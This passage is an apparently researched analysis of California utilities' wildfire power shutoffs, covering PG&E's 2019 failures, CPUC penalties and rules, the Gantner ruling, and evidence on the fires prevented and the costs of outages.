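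The utilities have already agreed to track a better measure, the share of disabled and other vulnerable people who could use their essential medical equipment throughout a shutoff. But they rely on surveys for this, and state officials at the meetings worried that too few people respond. Deaf Link, a company that provides accessible communications, warned that surveys can undercount deaf people unless interpreters are available in person. PG&E replied that it wanted to add focus groups and direct conversations, and it has begun surveying people whose home electricity account is in someone else's name.

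PG&E reviewed its May and June shutoffs and identified nothing to improve in its support for these customers. Yet its contract with a new sign-language agency was not ready until after the June shutoff, so the agency did not interpret at either event. The resource centers did have interpreters available by video.

The sharpest dispute was over funding in Southern California. Edison had spent $2 million on its own version of the disability program, which ended after a "disallowance", a regulator's refusal to let a utility charge customers for an expense. Edison proposed to give local disability centers about $500,000 a year while it prepared its next funding request.

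The advocates said $500,000 was far too little. Divided among 11 centers, it comes to about $45,000 each, which would not pay for one full-time employee. The foundation and 211 argued that centers also need staff between shutoffs, because they can't build a service when the wind picks up. The State Council refused to treat the $500,000 as a fixed limit and said Edison should start from what people need. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services urged the company to look for money beyond its budget for disabled and vulnerable customers.

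Edison didn't dispute that ending the program had caused problems. Its survey found that people had used the program heavily and that communication had worsened after it ended. Respondents still needed help with power, transport and lodging. Edison agreed to collect more data on those needs, and the group arranged a separate meeting on how to help people directly during a shutoff.

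## 2019 to 2023: public anger, penalties, new rules and a court ruling

On October 18, 2019, six days after PG&E's first mass shutoff ended, the Commission held an emergency meeting where the company's executives admitted significant shortcomings. Governor Newsom pressed PG&E to make up for the hardship it had caused. In response, the company credited households $100 and small businesses $250, which cost its shareholders $86 million.

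Local governments also wanted money. Eight counties and the city of Santa Rosa told the Commission that PG&E had gone into the shutoffs unprepared, according to the CPUC ruling on the company's conduct. They asked for $100,000 for each local government that had activated its emergency center during the shutoffs, or up to $19.6 million for 38 counties and 158 cities. San José argued that cities should not have to pay for work that the Commission had told PG&E to plan and fund.

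### Whom people blamed

In mid-November 2019, researchers from four universities mailed survey invitations to 15,000 addresses in and around the areas PG&E had blacked out. They left out Sonoma County because of the Kincade Fire. About one in 20 people responded, completing 911 surveys.

In the outage areas, 44 percent of respondents said they had lost power for three days or more. Most had bought extra food and gasoline beforehand. The 155 people who reported what they had spent on preparations averaged $327, more than three times the household credit. That average may be too high, since people who spent a lot had more reason to answer an optional question.

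The survey also asked people to explain in their own words why the power had gone off. Of the 426 who did so, 53 percent mentioned the weather or fire danger and 28 percent mentioned negligence or corruption at PG&E. Some in the second group thought the company cared only about its own liability. Only 1 percent blamed the government.

The researchers matched 338 people who had been through a planned outage with 195 similar people who had not. Among those who had lost power, 44 percent completely distrusted their utility and 73 percent held it completely responsible for the shutoffs, compared with 32 percent and 64 percent of the others. But losing power had no measurable effect on people's opinions of Newsom, President Trump or local officials.

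So few people answered that the raw percentages are a poor guide to opinion across northern California. Those who replied to the letter may have been angrier than those who didn't, and 86 percent of them owned their homes. The comparison between the matched groups is more reliable because everyone in both groups had chosen to answer.

The anger does not seem to have been about the idea of cutting power. In a survey, the typical respondent was willing to go without electricity for about nine days a year to reduce the risk of wildfires. Respondents also said they would pay about $22 a month to avoid planned shutoffs and about $59 a month to bury power lines, though people often overstate in surveys what they would pay. Fewer than a quarter wanted PG&E to remain privately owned.

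### The penalty on PG&E

The Commission opened two cases in November 2019. One concerned only PG&E's handling of its three big October shutoffs, including the failed website and the missed warnings. In May 2021, an administrative law judge proposed a penalty of $106,003,000 and explained how it was calculated. The Commission adopted that total in September in Decision 21-09-026.

| Violation | Calculation | Penalty |
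|---|---|---|
| Website unavailable | 4 days at $100,000, plus $518,000 of the site's costs | $918,000 |
| Inaccurate outage maps | 4 days at $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Data portals inaccessible | 4 local governments at $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Customers not warned, October 9 to 12 | 22,000 at $600 | $13,200,000 |
| Customers not warned, later two shutoffs | 28,000 at $3,000 | $84,000,000 |
| Electricity sales lost from unwarned customers | Credit to customers | $985,000 |
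| Medical Baseline customers not warned, October 9 to 12 | 600 at $2,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Medical Baseline customers not warned, later two shutoffs | 520 at $10,000 | $5,200,000 |

The penalty rates rose after the first shutoff because PG&E knew by then that its warnings were not reaching some people. The judge cleared the company of another charge, understaffing its call centers.

PG&E argued that it deserved no penalty for "failing to achieve perfection" in the largest shutoffs California had ever had. It said it had no contact details for more than 20,000 of the accounts it had failed to warn, because some customers had not responded to its requests for them. That defense is fair, but by PG&E's own figures it covered only a little over 40 percent of the missed warnings. The judge also thought the company could have done more to get the details, especially from Medical Baseline customers.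 After the judge's ruling, PG&E acknowledged that it "fell short of what our customers expect and deserve", according to KTVU's *CPUC fines PG&E $106M for 2019 shutoffs, website unavailability*.

The company had to pay much less than the headline figure. The Commission subtracted the $86 million in credits that PG&E had already given at Newsom's urging, which left $20,003,000. Skala (2022), in *Disposition of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Advice Letter*, set out where the money was to go:

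- $12,185,000 in bill credits to customers in the affected areas
- $6,400,000 in bill credits to Medical Baseline customers in those areas
- $1,418,000 to PG&E's program that provides backup batteries to disabled customers

Skala, who ran the Commission's energy staff, wrote that PG&E could identify the customers due a credit as those it had cut off without direct notice. Divided among about 50,000 of them, the general credit would come to roughly $240 each, while Medical Baseline customers would get roughly $5,700 each. The Commission's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, wanted the general credit to vary with the harm each customer had suffered, but the decision required equal amounts. PG&E asked the Commission to reconsider the penalty, and later won an extension until April 15, 2022 to issue the credits. It worried that a credit could pay off a customer's overdue bill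 and so disqualify them from state help with the debt.

The judge had called for a "severe penalty", but $20 million was about 0.1 percent of the $18.2 billion that the Commission had authorized PG&E to collect from customers in 2019. It was also less than the $21.7 million proposed by the consumer group The Utility Reform Network, an amount PG&E had conceded was within a reasonable range. The Public Advocates Office had asked for $165.7 million, most of it for switches that would let PG&E black out smaller areas. The judge left that question to PG&E's next rate case. The local governments got nothing because the judge considered the link between PG&E's violations and the $100,000 payments they wanted too weak.

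### Failing to weigh the harm

The other case covered all three utilities. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma said it would look at whether they had used shutoffs as a last resort, according to KTVU's *CPUC launches formal investigation into PG&E power shutoffs*. The case ended on June 3, 2021, with Decision 21-06-014.

The Commission found that PG&E, Edison and SDG&E had each broken many of its guidelines in late 2019. Larson reported that all three, to differing degrees, had coordinated poorly with public safety partners and given too little thought to people with disabilities and other needs. PG&E's particular failures included publicizing its community resource centers too little and providing inadequate services there.

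The Commission's most serious finding was that PG&E, in deciding to cut power, had neither identified nor evaluated the possible safety risks of its shutoffs. The guidelines required a utility to identify the dangers a shutoff would create and then weigh them against the fire danger it would remove. The Commission had already listed 15 kinds of harm in 2009. According to Larson, the failures of all three companies included not reasonably considering these risks.

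A utility that skips this comparison may still make the right choice, since the wind could be so dangerous that any careful analysis would favor a shutoff. The Commission did not say that the utilities should have left the power on in 2019. Three weeks later, it renamed its safety staff's routine work a "compliance review" to make clear that the staff check whether a utility followed the rules.

The Commission was "reluctant to impose monetary penalties" in this case. It said it wanted to balance the need for shutoffs in 2019 against the equally compelling need to carry them out safely. Part of the reason may be that a large fine for cutting power could make a utility hesitate to do so in the next windstorm.

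The Commission chose to take away some revenue instead. It sets the total that a utility may collect in a year, and a utility that sells less electricity than expected can normally make up the difference through later rates. Customers could therefore pay for electricity they never received during a shutoff. The utilities had to give up this money for future shutoffs until they showed that they had improved at identifying, weighing and reporting the harm.

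Lost sales gave utilities little incentive to avoid a blackout when the alternative was a possible fire. In the PG&E penalty case, The Utility Reform Network put the average customer's electricity at $3.23 a day. At that rate, cutting off 735,000 customers for two days, roughly what PG&E did in early October 2019, would cost a utility less than $5 million, a tiny amount compared with the fire claims that had driven PG&E into bankruptcy.

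The decision's other orders were mostly about procedure. According to the CPUC, the utilities had to:

- hold regular meetings to share what they had learned
- train everyone involved in planning shutoffs in the state's emergency management system
- improve communication with customers who need electricity for medical reasons
- be more open about how they decide to cut power
- report every year on their progress with the guidelines
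- help the Commission's staff design a standard post-event report

The standard report required every company to answer the same questions, which made it harder for one to leave out how it weighed the harm and easier for outsiders to compare the answers.

### New rules in 2020 and 2021

While these cases were under way, the Commission twice added to its 2019 guidelines. Decision 20-05-051, adopted on May 28, 2020, introduced the 24-hour deadline for restoring power. That deadline would have done little for many customers in late October 2019, because the second storm came so soon after the first.

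The same decision covered practice drills, resource centers, backup power for transport, and how to warn people when phones are down. It also provided for regional working groups and advisory boards. In the version a CPUC judge had proposed that January, the groups would bring together utilities, local and tribal governments, phone companies and disability representatives, partly so that communities could check whether a utility had fixed the problems from its last shutoff. The judge wanted the boards modeled on one that SDG&E already had.

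Decision 21-06-034 followed on June 24, 2021. In its announcement, the CPUC said it now required a "results-based approach" to warning people and limiting harm. Several of the new rules responded directly to what had gone wrong in 2019 and 2020:

- Each utility must hold a yearly exercise that uses the same decision-makers and communication channels as a real shutoff.
- Resource centers must have chargers that can power medical devices, as well as mobile phone service, water, chairs, restrooms and staff who can answer questions.
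- Each utility must run a program for customers who need electricity to stay alive, with adequate support for as long as the shutoff is expected to last.
- A senior vice president must meet at least quarterly with state agencies and community groups that serve disabled people.
- Each utility must survey these customers every year on whether they knew about the shutoffs and could keep essential equipment running.
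- Each utility must report before the season on its preparations and after it on what happened to customers.

The support program was the most ambitious of these. Shutoffs usually last longer than the batteries in medical equipment, so "adequate" support could mean several spare batteries or a hotel room for each person.

The decision also widened the list of critical facilities, so more facilities received advance notice and help assessing their need for backup power. Counties won the right to see each utility's list on request, according to CSAC's *CPUC Issues Decision on PSPS Mitigation for Utilities* (2021), a bulletin from the state association of counties. A county may know about a nursing home or a well pump that the utility has missed. The Commission also defined two kinds of warning error. A false positive is a warning to someone whose power then stays on, and a false negative is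 a shutoff without a warning.

The California Public Utilities Commission said that a duty to weigh harm was already implicit in its earlier rules and in the law on safe service. It again declined to set fixed triggers for a shutoff. A utility must compare the dangers every time, but the Commission did not say how much weight to give a day without power against a given chance of fire.

A utility that breaks these rules still has the authority to cut power. In 2018 the Commission said it expected utilities to use their best judgment in an emergency even if they had missed some requirements, provided they explained the lapses afterwards. This is sensible in a windstorm, when a utility should not leave a dangerous line live because it made a phone call late. But the Commission must then rely almost entirely on action it takes after a shutoff to make utilities follow the rules.

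The Commission continued to impose fines. California's utilities faced $22 million in penalties over their 2020 shutoffs, which had gone more smoothly than those of 2019, according to CBS News' *PG&E Among California Utilities Fined $22M Over 2020 Power Shutoffs*. The Commission's staff had proposed $12 million of that for PG&E. In November 2024, a draft CPUC resolution proposed a penalty of $1,753,100 for PG&E's 2021 shutoffs.

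In July 2020, in a separate proceeding on disaster relief, the Commission ordered mobile phone companies to have 72 hours of backup power in areas of high fire threat so that they could maintain a minimum level of service during an outage. It set a similar requirement for landline companies in February 2021. Seventy-two hours would have covered the average outage of late October 2019 but not the longest. People at home still needed their own way to charge a phone.

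### Gantner v. PG&E

In 2019 Anthony Gantner, of St. Helena in the Napa Valley, filed a class action in PG&E's bankruptcy case, seeking $2.5 billion in compensation for residents and business owners. He had been without power for eight or nine days, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E ducks negligence suit over wildfire prevention shutoffs*. The claim covered spoiled food, lost business, homes without running water and the cost of other sources of light and power.

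Gantner argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its lines for decades, not that it should have left the power on. On this view, a customer whose food spoiled during a shutoff was as much a victim of bad maintenance as someone whose house had burned down.

The bankruptcy court dismissed the case, and a federal district court agreed. The federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court to settle the state law at issue. On November 20, 2023, all seven justices ruled for PG&E in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp.*, with an opinion by Liu (2023).

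Section 2106 of the Public Utilities Code lets people sue a utility for the harm it causes by breaking the law, but section 1759 bars most courts from interfering with the Commission's work. Under earlier cases, section 1759 blocks a lawsuit if the Commission had the authority to adopt a policy and did so, and the lawsuit would undermine that policy. Both sides accepted that the Commission had the authority to regulate shutoffs and had used it, so the court had to decide whether Gantner's suit would interfere with that regulation.

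Liu held that it would, first by affecting how utilities decide whether to cut power. The Commission wants a utility to compare the danger of a fire with the danger of a blackout. A utility that might also owe billions of dollars for the blackout could be tempted to leave a dangerous line on. Gantner replied that the Commission's rules already forbid utilities to consider such liability. Liu answered that, even if they do, the prospect of damages would make utilities more likely to consider it anyway.

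The court also relied on its 2002 ruling that people could not sue a water company over contamination in drinking water that was within the Commission's limits, but could sue if the water exceeded them. Liu treated a shutoff that followed the rules like water that met the standard. He recognized that the comparison was imperfect, because the Commission had considered the water harmless but knew that shutoffs hurt people. He answered that the Commission had accepted that harm to prevent fires.

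A lawsuit would also have created a second review alongside the Commission's own. A jury would have had to decide whether PG&E could have avoided the shutoffs by maintaining its lines better over many years, whereas the Commission's review concentrates on the weather and the state of the grid when the utility makes its decision. But this part of the reasoning is generous to the Commission. The Commission had thoroughly investigated warnings, websites and the failure to weigh harm, but as of June 2021 it had not reviewed whether cutting the power was reasonable, although it had the authority to do so.

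Liu added that the suit could interfere with the Commission's control of rates, partly by pushing utilities to maintain and improve their lines faster than the Commission had budgeted for. Many customers would have welcomed faster work, but the Commission has to consider the cost because customers generally pay for such work through their bills.

### What the ruling left open

Gantner warned that utilities would "get a free pass for their own negligence". Liu replied that customers could still seek a remedy from the Commission. They can file a formal complaint, ask the Commission to order a utility to change its conduct, take part in its rulemaking, or comment on a utility's annual wildfire plan. The Commission can fine the utility or reduce what the utility may collect, but it cannot award damages, so none of these steps would compensate Gantner for eight days without power. Liu accepted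 that some customers might never receive compensation and said they should take the matter to the Legislature.

Loretta Lynch, a former president of the Commission, sided with Gantner, as did a former Commission judge and a law professor. In a brief to the court, Lynch (2022) argued that the Commission should not be able to shield a utility from lawsuits merely by authorizing one step in the events that led to the harm. Edison and SDG&E filed a brief supporting PG&E, and so did the Commission.

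Both sides had a point about incentives. Over the years, the threat of damages would give a utility a reason to replace worn hooks and clear trees so that it would need fewer shutoffs. But on the night of a windstorm, it would be too late for maintenance, and the utility could avoid damages only by keeping the power on. The court gave more weight to the risk that a utility would do so. Fines for poor maintenance, which a utility would owe whether or not it cut the power, would avoid this problem but would not compensate anyone for a blackout.

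The ruling is narrower than a general immunity. The court did not decide whether customers can sue when a utility negligently breaks the Commission's shutoff rules, which could matter to someone who relied on a ventilator and received no warning. Liu also left open the possibility of a carefully limited suit over poor maintenance, provided the suit did not conflict with the shutoff rules. The court did not rule on Tariff Rule 14, under which PG&E said it could not be liable for a shutoff that, in its "sole opinion", was necessary for safety. The question that the Commission put off in 2012 was therefore still unanswered 11 years later.

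### Who pays for a shutoff

Critics had said since 2009 that shutoffs move the cost of wildfires from a utility's shareholders to its customers. There is good evidence for this. PG&E can owe billions of dollars under inverse condemnation if its lines burn down a town, but if it blacks out the town, residents pay for their own generators and spoiled food. After *Gantner*, they can't recover that money in court as long as the company followed the rules. The $2.5 billion that Gantner sought may have been too high, but it was more than 20 times PG&E's entire penalty, which was for failures such as missed warnings and not for the blackouts themselves.

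However, shareholders do not bear all the losses from a wildfire. The people who lose their lives or homes bear much of them, and they are often the utility's customers. Customers can also pay some of what the utility owes through their rates. The CPUC says the Legislature passed Assembly Bill 1054, a major wildfire law, in 2019 partly because utilities' liability was costing customers more. A shutoff that prevents a fire can therefore save customers money as well as protect them.

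Better maintenance would also have cost customers money. The survey gave respondents an estimate of more than $525 billion for burying all of California's overhead lines, and customers would pay most of a bill like that. The accusation is strongest where a utility could have avoided a shutoff through ordinary upkeep that customers had already paid for. This was Gantner's main claim, but no court heard the evidence on it.

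Shutoffs also shift the burden from some customers to others. Everyone on PG&E's network pays for stronger lines through their rates, but a shutoff falls on the people who live where the wind is dangerous or whose power passes through such areas. A city customer who never loses power may save money when PG&E cuts off a canyon instead of rebuilding the line that serves it. Neither the penalty nor the new rules changed that, because the credits were at most a few hundred dollars for the great majority of customers and the Commission did not require utilities to pay people for future shutoffs.

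## 2020 to 2024: smaller shutoffs and the evidence on fires prevented

PG&E cut power to more than 2 million customers in 2019, 653,000 in 2020 and 80,400 in 2021, according to Courthouse News. Most of the decline came from smaller shutoffs, which affected an average of nearly 290,000 customers each in 2019 and about 16,000 in 2021. The number of shutoffs fell only from seven to five over the same period.

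The pattern was different for the southern companies. Specht (2022), in *California Utilities Shut Off Power for Fewer People*, plotted the Commission's data through October 2021 and found that Edison's and SDG&E's totals both peaked in 2020. Edison's later totals come from LAist's *California's blackout dilemma* (2025).

| Year | PG&E customers cut off | Edison customers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | More than 2 million | About 183,000 in October and November |
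| 2020 | 653,000 | More than in 2019 |
| 2021 | 80,400 | Fewer than in 2020, as of October |
| 2022 | Apparently none | At least one shutoff |
| 2023 | Two shutoffs | 34,000 |
| 2024 | Six shutoffs, smaller than those of 2019 and 2020 | About 137,000 |

These totals generally count a customer once for each shutoff that affected them. The 2022 entries are inferred from the CPUC's list of yearly data filings, which shows only Edison filing for that year. The lack of a filing from SDG&E implies that it cut off nobody in 2022, after cutting off 27,703 customers in late 2019. PG&E (2024) told the CPUC that it prepared for four shutoffs in 2023 and carried out two.

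The outages did not get much shorter at first. Specht found that they still averaged one to two days in 2021 and kept affecting the same places. PG&E switched off one circuit, Big Bend 1101, six times in 2019, five times in 2020 and twice in the first ten months of 2021. That circuit serves about 200 customers and started the second fire on the morning of the Camp Fire.

### Why the shutoffs shrank

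The utilities got better at limiting their shutoffs, but the autumn of 2019 was also exceptionally dry and windy. *Population exposure to pre-emptive de-energization aimed at averting wildfires in Northern California* (Abatzoglou, Smith and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much of the outage the weather explains. The study applied PG&E's published criteria for wind, humidity and dry vegetation to modeled hourly weather from 2000 to 2013, and counted the people living in each shutoff zone. It reported the result in person-days, each equal to one person without power for a day.

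In an average year, the criteria called for 1.6 million person-days of outage, with a range from 0.3 million to 4.1 million. When Abatzoglou and colleagues applied the same criteria to the weather of 2019, they got just over 8 million. PG&E's actual shutoffs that year came to about 12 million person-days, roughly 50% more than its own criteria seemed to require. The researchers suggest that the company may have become more cautious after the Camp Fire, used different weather models or defined dry vegetation differently.

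A return to average weather would have reduced the outages by about 80 percent, from 8 million to 1.6 million, even if PG&E had learned nothing. The number of customers it shut off fell by about two thirds in 2020, which ordinary weather could explain. The 96 percent fall by 2021 is harder to attribute to luck, although a mild year could have produced much of it.

Better forecasts can make a large difference because the results are sensitive to wind speed. Lowering the wind threshold by one meter per second, or about 2 mph, more than tripled the number of people affected. A forecast that slightly overestimates wind speed would have a similar effect. PG&E has added weather stations and cameras since 2018. In August 2024 it adopted a new version of its fire potential index that selects smaller areas, according to PG&E's *2026–2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan*.

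Among changes to the network itself, switches probably made the biggest difference. They had already spared hundreds of thousands of customers in late October 2019, and PG&E then installed more. In a statement that YubaNet published, the company said its September 2020 shutoff affected 50 percent fewer customers than similar events in 2019. That figure depends on which events PG&E considered similar.

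Local generators have helped far fewer people. PG&E had 13 microgrids on its distribution network and planned to place generators at eight of them before the fire season (PG&E 2024). A microgrid can keep a clinic or a town center running, but 13 of them barely change a total in the hundreds of thousands.

Hardening also explains little of the early decline, because there was so little of it. By the end of 2023 PG&E had buried roughly 900 miles of line, compared with about 25,000 miles of overhead distribution line in high-risk areas. Customers on a buried line can still lose power if it is fed by an overhead line that PG&E has to switch off.

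PG&E also eased one of its longer shutoffs in 2024 by restoring a line between two spells of dangerous wind, which gave customers time to cool their homes and charge their devices.

Climate change may bring drier autumns, which would push the totals back up. When Abatzoglou and colleagues assumed that vegetation in October and November stayed as dry as it usually is in September, their estimate of person-days of shutoffs rose by 70 percent.

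### Fast-trip settings

As its shutoffs shrank, PG&E added a different kind of outage. In 2021 it tried fast-trip settings on 11,500 miles of line, and in 2022 it extended them to all its high-risk distribution lines.

PG&E (2022) reported that ignitions on the pilot lines fell 80 percent from the average of the previous three years. For 2024, PG&E's *EPSS fact sheet 2025* (2025) gives a reduction of 65 percent on days of elevated danger, compared with 2018 to 2020. Such comparisons can mislead if the weather differs between periods. PG&E also publishes a weather-adjusted ignition rate for all its high-risk areas, and by that measure the reduction in 2024 was about 44 percent. The ignition rate was lower in 2022 and 2023.

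The most careful estimate comes from *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector* (2025), by Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, economists and engineers at Berkeley. They trained a computer model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019 to estimate the daily chance, on each of PG&E's high-risk circuits, that a tree or branch touching the line would start a fire if PG&E took no new precautions. They then compared ignitions before and after PG&E introduced the settings, adjusting for each circuit's estimated risk. The comparison included only days dangerous enough for PG&E to turn the settings on, or earlier days when it would have done so had they existed.

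The settings reduced ignitions on those days by 82 percent, with a confidence interval of 67 to 90 percent. This is strong evidence that they work, but it is a comparison over time, so other improvements at PG&E, such as better inspections, may account for part of the effect.

The drawback of fast-trip settings is that they cut power without warning. CPUC's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2022) reports frequent outages lasting hours or even days. Warner and colleagues put fast-trip outages at six to seven million customer-hours a year in 2022 and 2023, much less than the total of about 52 million that the shutoffs of late October 2019 caused in a single week.

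Fast-trip outages were also largely outside the shutoff rules, and in September 2022 the Commission was still inviting comments on whether to regulate them. PG&E must now account for each one in a monthly filing. Its *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings (EPSS) Outages Monthly Report* (2026) shows that the utility must count the affected schools, hospitals, Medical Baseline customers and households with wells, describe its efforts to restore power within 60 minutes, and report how often each circuit has tripped.

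### Damage on dead lines

The main evidence that shutoffs prevent fires is the damage crews find on the lines afterwards. PG&E's patrols reported 193 cases after the shutoff of October 9 to 12, 2019, and 441 after the two storms later that month. Across 27 shutoffs from 2019 to 2024, the company counted 1,439 cases of damage or hazard, which it said "had the potential to become catastrophic fires".

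The counts also suggest that PG&E was getting better at choosing which lines to shut off. It found 442 cases in its five shutoffs in 2021, or one for every 180 customers without power, compared with one for every 2,100 in late October 2019. Stronger local winds or more thorough patrols could also explain the higher rate.

A branch on a dead line shows that the wind was strong enough to put it there. The shutoff prevented a catastrophe only if the branch would also have caused an arc on a live line, the arc would have lit the vegetation, and the fire would have escaped the first crews and reached people or buildings. PG&E judged that only 116 of the 193 cases in early October could have caused an arc, and two of those were in places with nothing to burn.

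Most fires started by power lines stay small. Warner and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of PG&E's ignitions from 2015 to 2023 grew beyond 10 acres, and about 0.5 percent passed 10,000 acres. If 422 of the damaged spots in late October 2019, the number that later analysis used, had each started a fire with those average odds of growing, about 19 of the fires would have exceeded 10 acres and about two would have exceeded 10,000.

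The true number could be higher, because a fire spreads much more easily in a windstorm than on an average day. It could also be lower, because many of the spots might never have ignited. Damage counts also miss some of the benefit, because two wires that swing into each other without current may leave no mark for a patrol to find.

### Simulated fires

The Commission's safety staff hired Technosylva, the firm whose software PG&E uses every day, to estimate what might have burned if the power had stayed on in 2019. For each damaged spot where PG&E thought an arc was likely, the firm simulated a fire spreading for 24 hours. It ran each simulation about 100 times, varying the wind speed and fuel moisture. The results for the two largest events appear in Technosylva's *PSPS 2019 Event Wildfire Risk Analysis* and its *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021).

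| | October 9 to 12 | October 26 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fires | 114 | 422 |
| Acres burned | 324,000 | 3,056,000 |
| Buildings affected | 22,400 | 257,570 |
| People affected | 44,900 | 421,271 |

PG&E has presented the larger figures as fact. It says on its website that the simulation showed that the shutoff "had prevented fires" that would have burned more than 3 million acres. The simulation can't show that, because Technosylva assumed that every likely arc would start a fire and that nobody would fight the fires. In some cases, it also moved the start of a fire to the time of the most dangerous weather within 12 hours.

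Technosylva added up the results of all 422 fires, some of which overlapped, so the totals count some land and buildings more than once. Two of the 12 most damaging fires started inside the area that the worst one would have burned. PG&E also decided which damage was likely to arc, and it had an interest in showing that the shutoff had been necessary. CPUC's *Technosylva Reports on 2019 PSPS Events, issued July 9, 2021* (2021) states that CPUC staff had not independently validated the reports' findings.

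The simulated windstorm can be compared with a real one in October 2017, when PG&E's lines were live. By the company's count, the fires north of San Francisco that month burned 387,551 acres and affected 3,379 buildings. The winds of late October 2019 may have been stronger, but it is hard to believe they would have put 76 times as many buildings in the path of a fire.

The simulations are more useful for comparing places than for estimating a total. The worst simulated fire, in Solano County, reached 6,927 buildings, while 115 of the 422 fires affected fewer than 100 people each, and 16 affected nobody. Technosylva concluded that shutting off power to some of those areas might not be worthwhile. A remote fire can still do great damage after the first 24 hours, so that conclusion warrants some caution.

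### Fires that started anyway

Firefighting agencies recorded 140 wildfires in California from October 26 to 29, 2019, and 54 of them were inside the areas PG&E had blacked out. Technosylva did not give their causes, so the count does not show whether candles or generators started any of them, as the Commission had feared in 2009.

Shutoffs also cannot prevent fires on lines that the utility leaves on, as happened with the Kincade Fire, and they do not help when the weather falls short of the shutoff criteria. Abatzoglou and colleagues found that many of the large power-line fires between 2000 and 2013 began on days when the wind was well below the threshold PG&E later used. PG&E's list of major fires includes the Zogg Fire of 2020, which burned 56,338 acres, and the Dixie Fire of 2021, which burned 963,309. It includes no catastrophic fire for 2023 and none that destroyed buildings in 2024.

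PG&E estimates that shutoffs are 95 percent effective at reducing the risk of catastrophic wildfire. Warner and colleagues assumed that a tree touching a dead line has essentially no chance of starting a fire, and found that the recorded ignitions were consistent with this. The assumption is sound, but they did not measure the effect of shutoffs, which depends on how often the lines would have started fires if they had been on.

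Shutoffs have very probably prevented some serious fires, because crews found hundreds of damaged spots after the kind of weather that had produced disasters two years earlier. The number of fires prevented is unknown, and the simulated totals are far too high an estimate of the destruction avoided.

### What the outages cost

An early estimate put the cost of the 2019 shutoffs at $10 billion. Abatzoglou and colleagues cited it from a state Senate hearing and noted that it was comparable to the cost of many large fires. Over 12 million person-days without power, that is more than $800 per person per day, which seems high for most households.

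Warner and colleagues used much lower values. They estimated the value of lost load, which is the cost to a customer of each kilowatt-hour the utility fails to supply, and combined it with average electricity use. The hourly costs below follow from their figures.

| Customer | Share of outage hours | Cost per hour without power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary household | 85% | $2.40 |
| Medical Baseline household | 5% | $80 |
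| Small business | 9% | $47.50 |
| Medium or large business | 1% | $345 |

The weighted average is about $13.80 an hour for each customer, or roughly $110 a day for each person. The figure for medical customers is based on an assumption that losing power is very costly for them, not on the hospital studies. Warner and colleagues also used the same hourly value regardless of how long an outage lasted or whether customers had warning, although a household's tenth hour without a refrigerator is probably worse than its first. Economists do not agree on the right values.

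*Economic Impacts of Wildfire Adaptation*, a preliminary paper by Horing, Sue Wing and Lisk (2022), tries to capture the wider effects with a simple model of each county's economy. In the model, a shutoff reduces the supply of electricity and a fire destroys buildings and their contents. Both losses affect production, prices and household welfare. In some counties, particular types of customer lost up to 10 percent of their normal autumn electricity.

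To estimate the benefit, Horing and colleagues took 35 of Technosylva's most damaging fires. In each of many random draws, they assumed that between one and all 35 of them would have happened without the shutoffs. The shutoffs reduced welfare by up to 1 percent in the worst-hit county, while the fires would have reduced it by up to 3 percent in some counties. On average the shutoffs did more good than harm, but some counties lost power and gained little protection.

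That result depends heavily on how many fires the researchers assumed. Their method assumes that about 18 of the 35 fires happen on average, and that everything inside a fire's boundary burns. They acknowledged that their estimate of the avoided fires was probably too high because it relied on the utilities' own judgment of the damage. But they also left out smoke, injuries and deaths, which would have raised the estimated harm from the fires. The study gives stronger support to the idea that a well-aimed shutoff can pay for itself than to any particular figure for 2019.

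### Shutoffs compared with trees, wires and switches

Shutoffs are only one way to reduce wildfire risk. Warner and colleagues compared four approaches by their cost per building saved from fire, including the cost of outages to customers.

Fast-trip settings were by far the cheapest option. Combining them with shutoffs cost more but was still cheaper, on average, than burying lines. Clearing extra trees and branches was the most expensive. PG&E had not prioritized its most dangerous circuits for this work, so the researchers could compare circuits that got the extra clearing with similar ones that did not. Clearing everything within 12 feet of the lines reduced ignitions by 48 percent, but the confidence interval ran from 3 to 73 percent. Because trees grow back, the researchers assumed the benefit would fade to nothing over ten years.

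Burying a line nearly eliminates the risk from trees for about 40 years, but it costs around $3 million a mile, and PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles. Warner and colleagues calculated that fast-trip settings and shutoffs could reduce risk by the same amount with little or no burial, and would save about $30 billion after counting the extra outages. They warned that utilities have a reason to prefer burial, since regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

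This comparison is more favorable to shutoffs than it first appears, because the researchers excluded the 2019 shutoffs as an exception, so it describes the smaller shutoffs that followed. It also measures the benefit only in buildings. A town with one road out might reasonably pay to bury its lines even at a high cost per building, because fast-trip settings leave about 18 percent of the ignition risk in place.

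### How likely must a fire be?

Whether a particular shutoff is worth its cost depends on how likely the lines are to start a disastrous fire if the power stays on. The break-even chance is

chance = cost of the shutoff ÷ (cost of the fire × share of the risk that the shutoff removes)

Take a shutoff of 100,000 customers for 48 hours, with these assumptions:

- Each customer loses $13.80 an hour on average, from the values above.
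- The utility spends $10 per customer-hour on patrols, staff and other costs, which is Warner and colleagues' central figure.
- The shutoff removes 95 percent of the risk, as PG&E estimates.
- The lines would start at most one disastrous fire.
- The shutoff itself causes no fires, and the only health costs are those built into the value for medical customers.

The outage totals 4.8 million customer-hours and costs about $114 million. PG&E's payments to victims and others are a rough guide to the cost of a fire. By March 31, 2026, it had paid $1.3 billion for the Kincade Fire and $2.0 billion for the Dixie Fire (PG&E 2026). The third row assumes a fire costing $15 billion, half of the $30 billion in claims that PG&E expected from the 2017 and 2018 fires. The last column replaces the $13.80 with about $103 an hour, the rate implied by the $10 billion estimate for 2019.

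| Cost of the fire | Break-even chance | Break-even chance with the higher outage cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 billion | 9% | 43% |
| $2.0 billion | 6% | 28% |
| $15 billion | 0.8% | 4% |

Whether a shutoff is justified depends as much on the likely consequences of a fire as on the chance of a spark. A chance of less than 1 in 100 is enough to justify this shutoff if the fire could destroy a town the size of Paradise, but not if the fire would be like Kincade.

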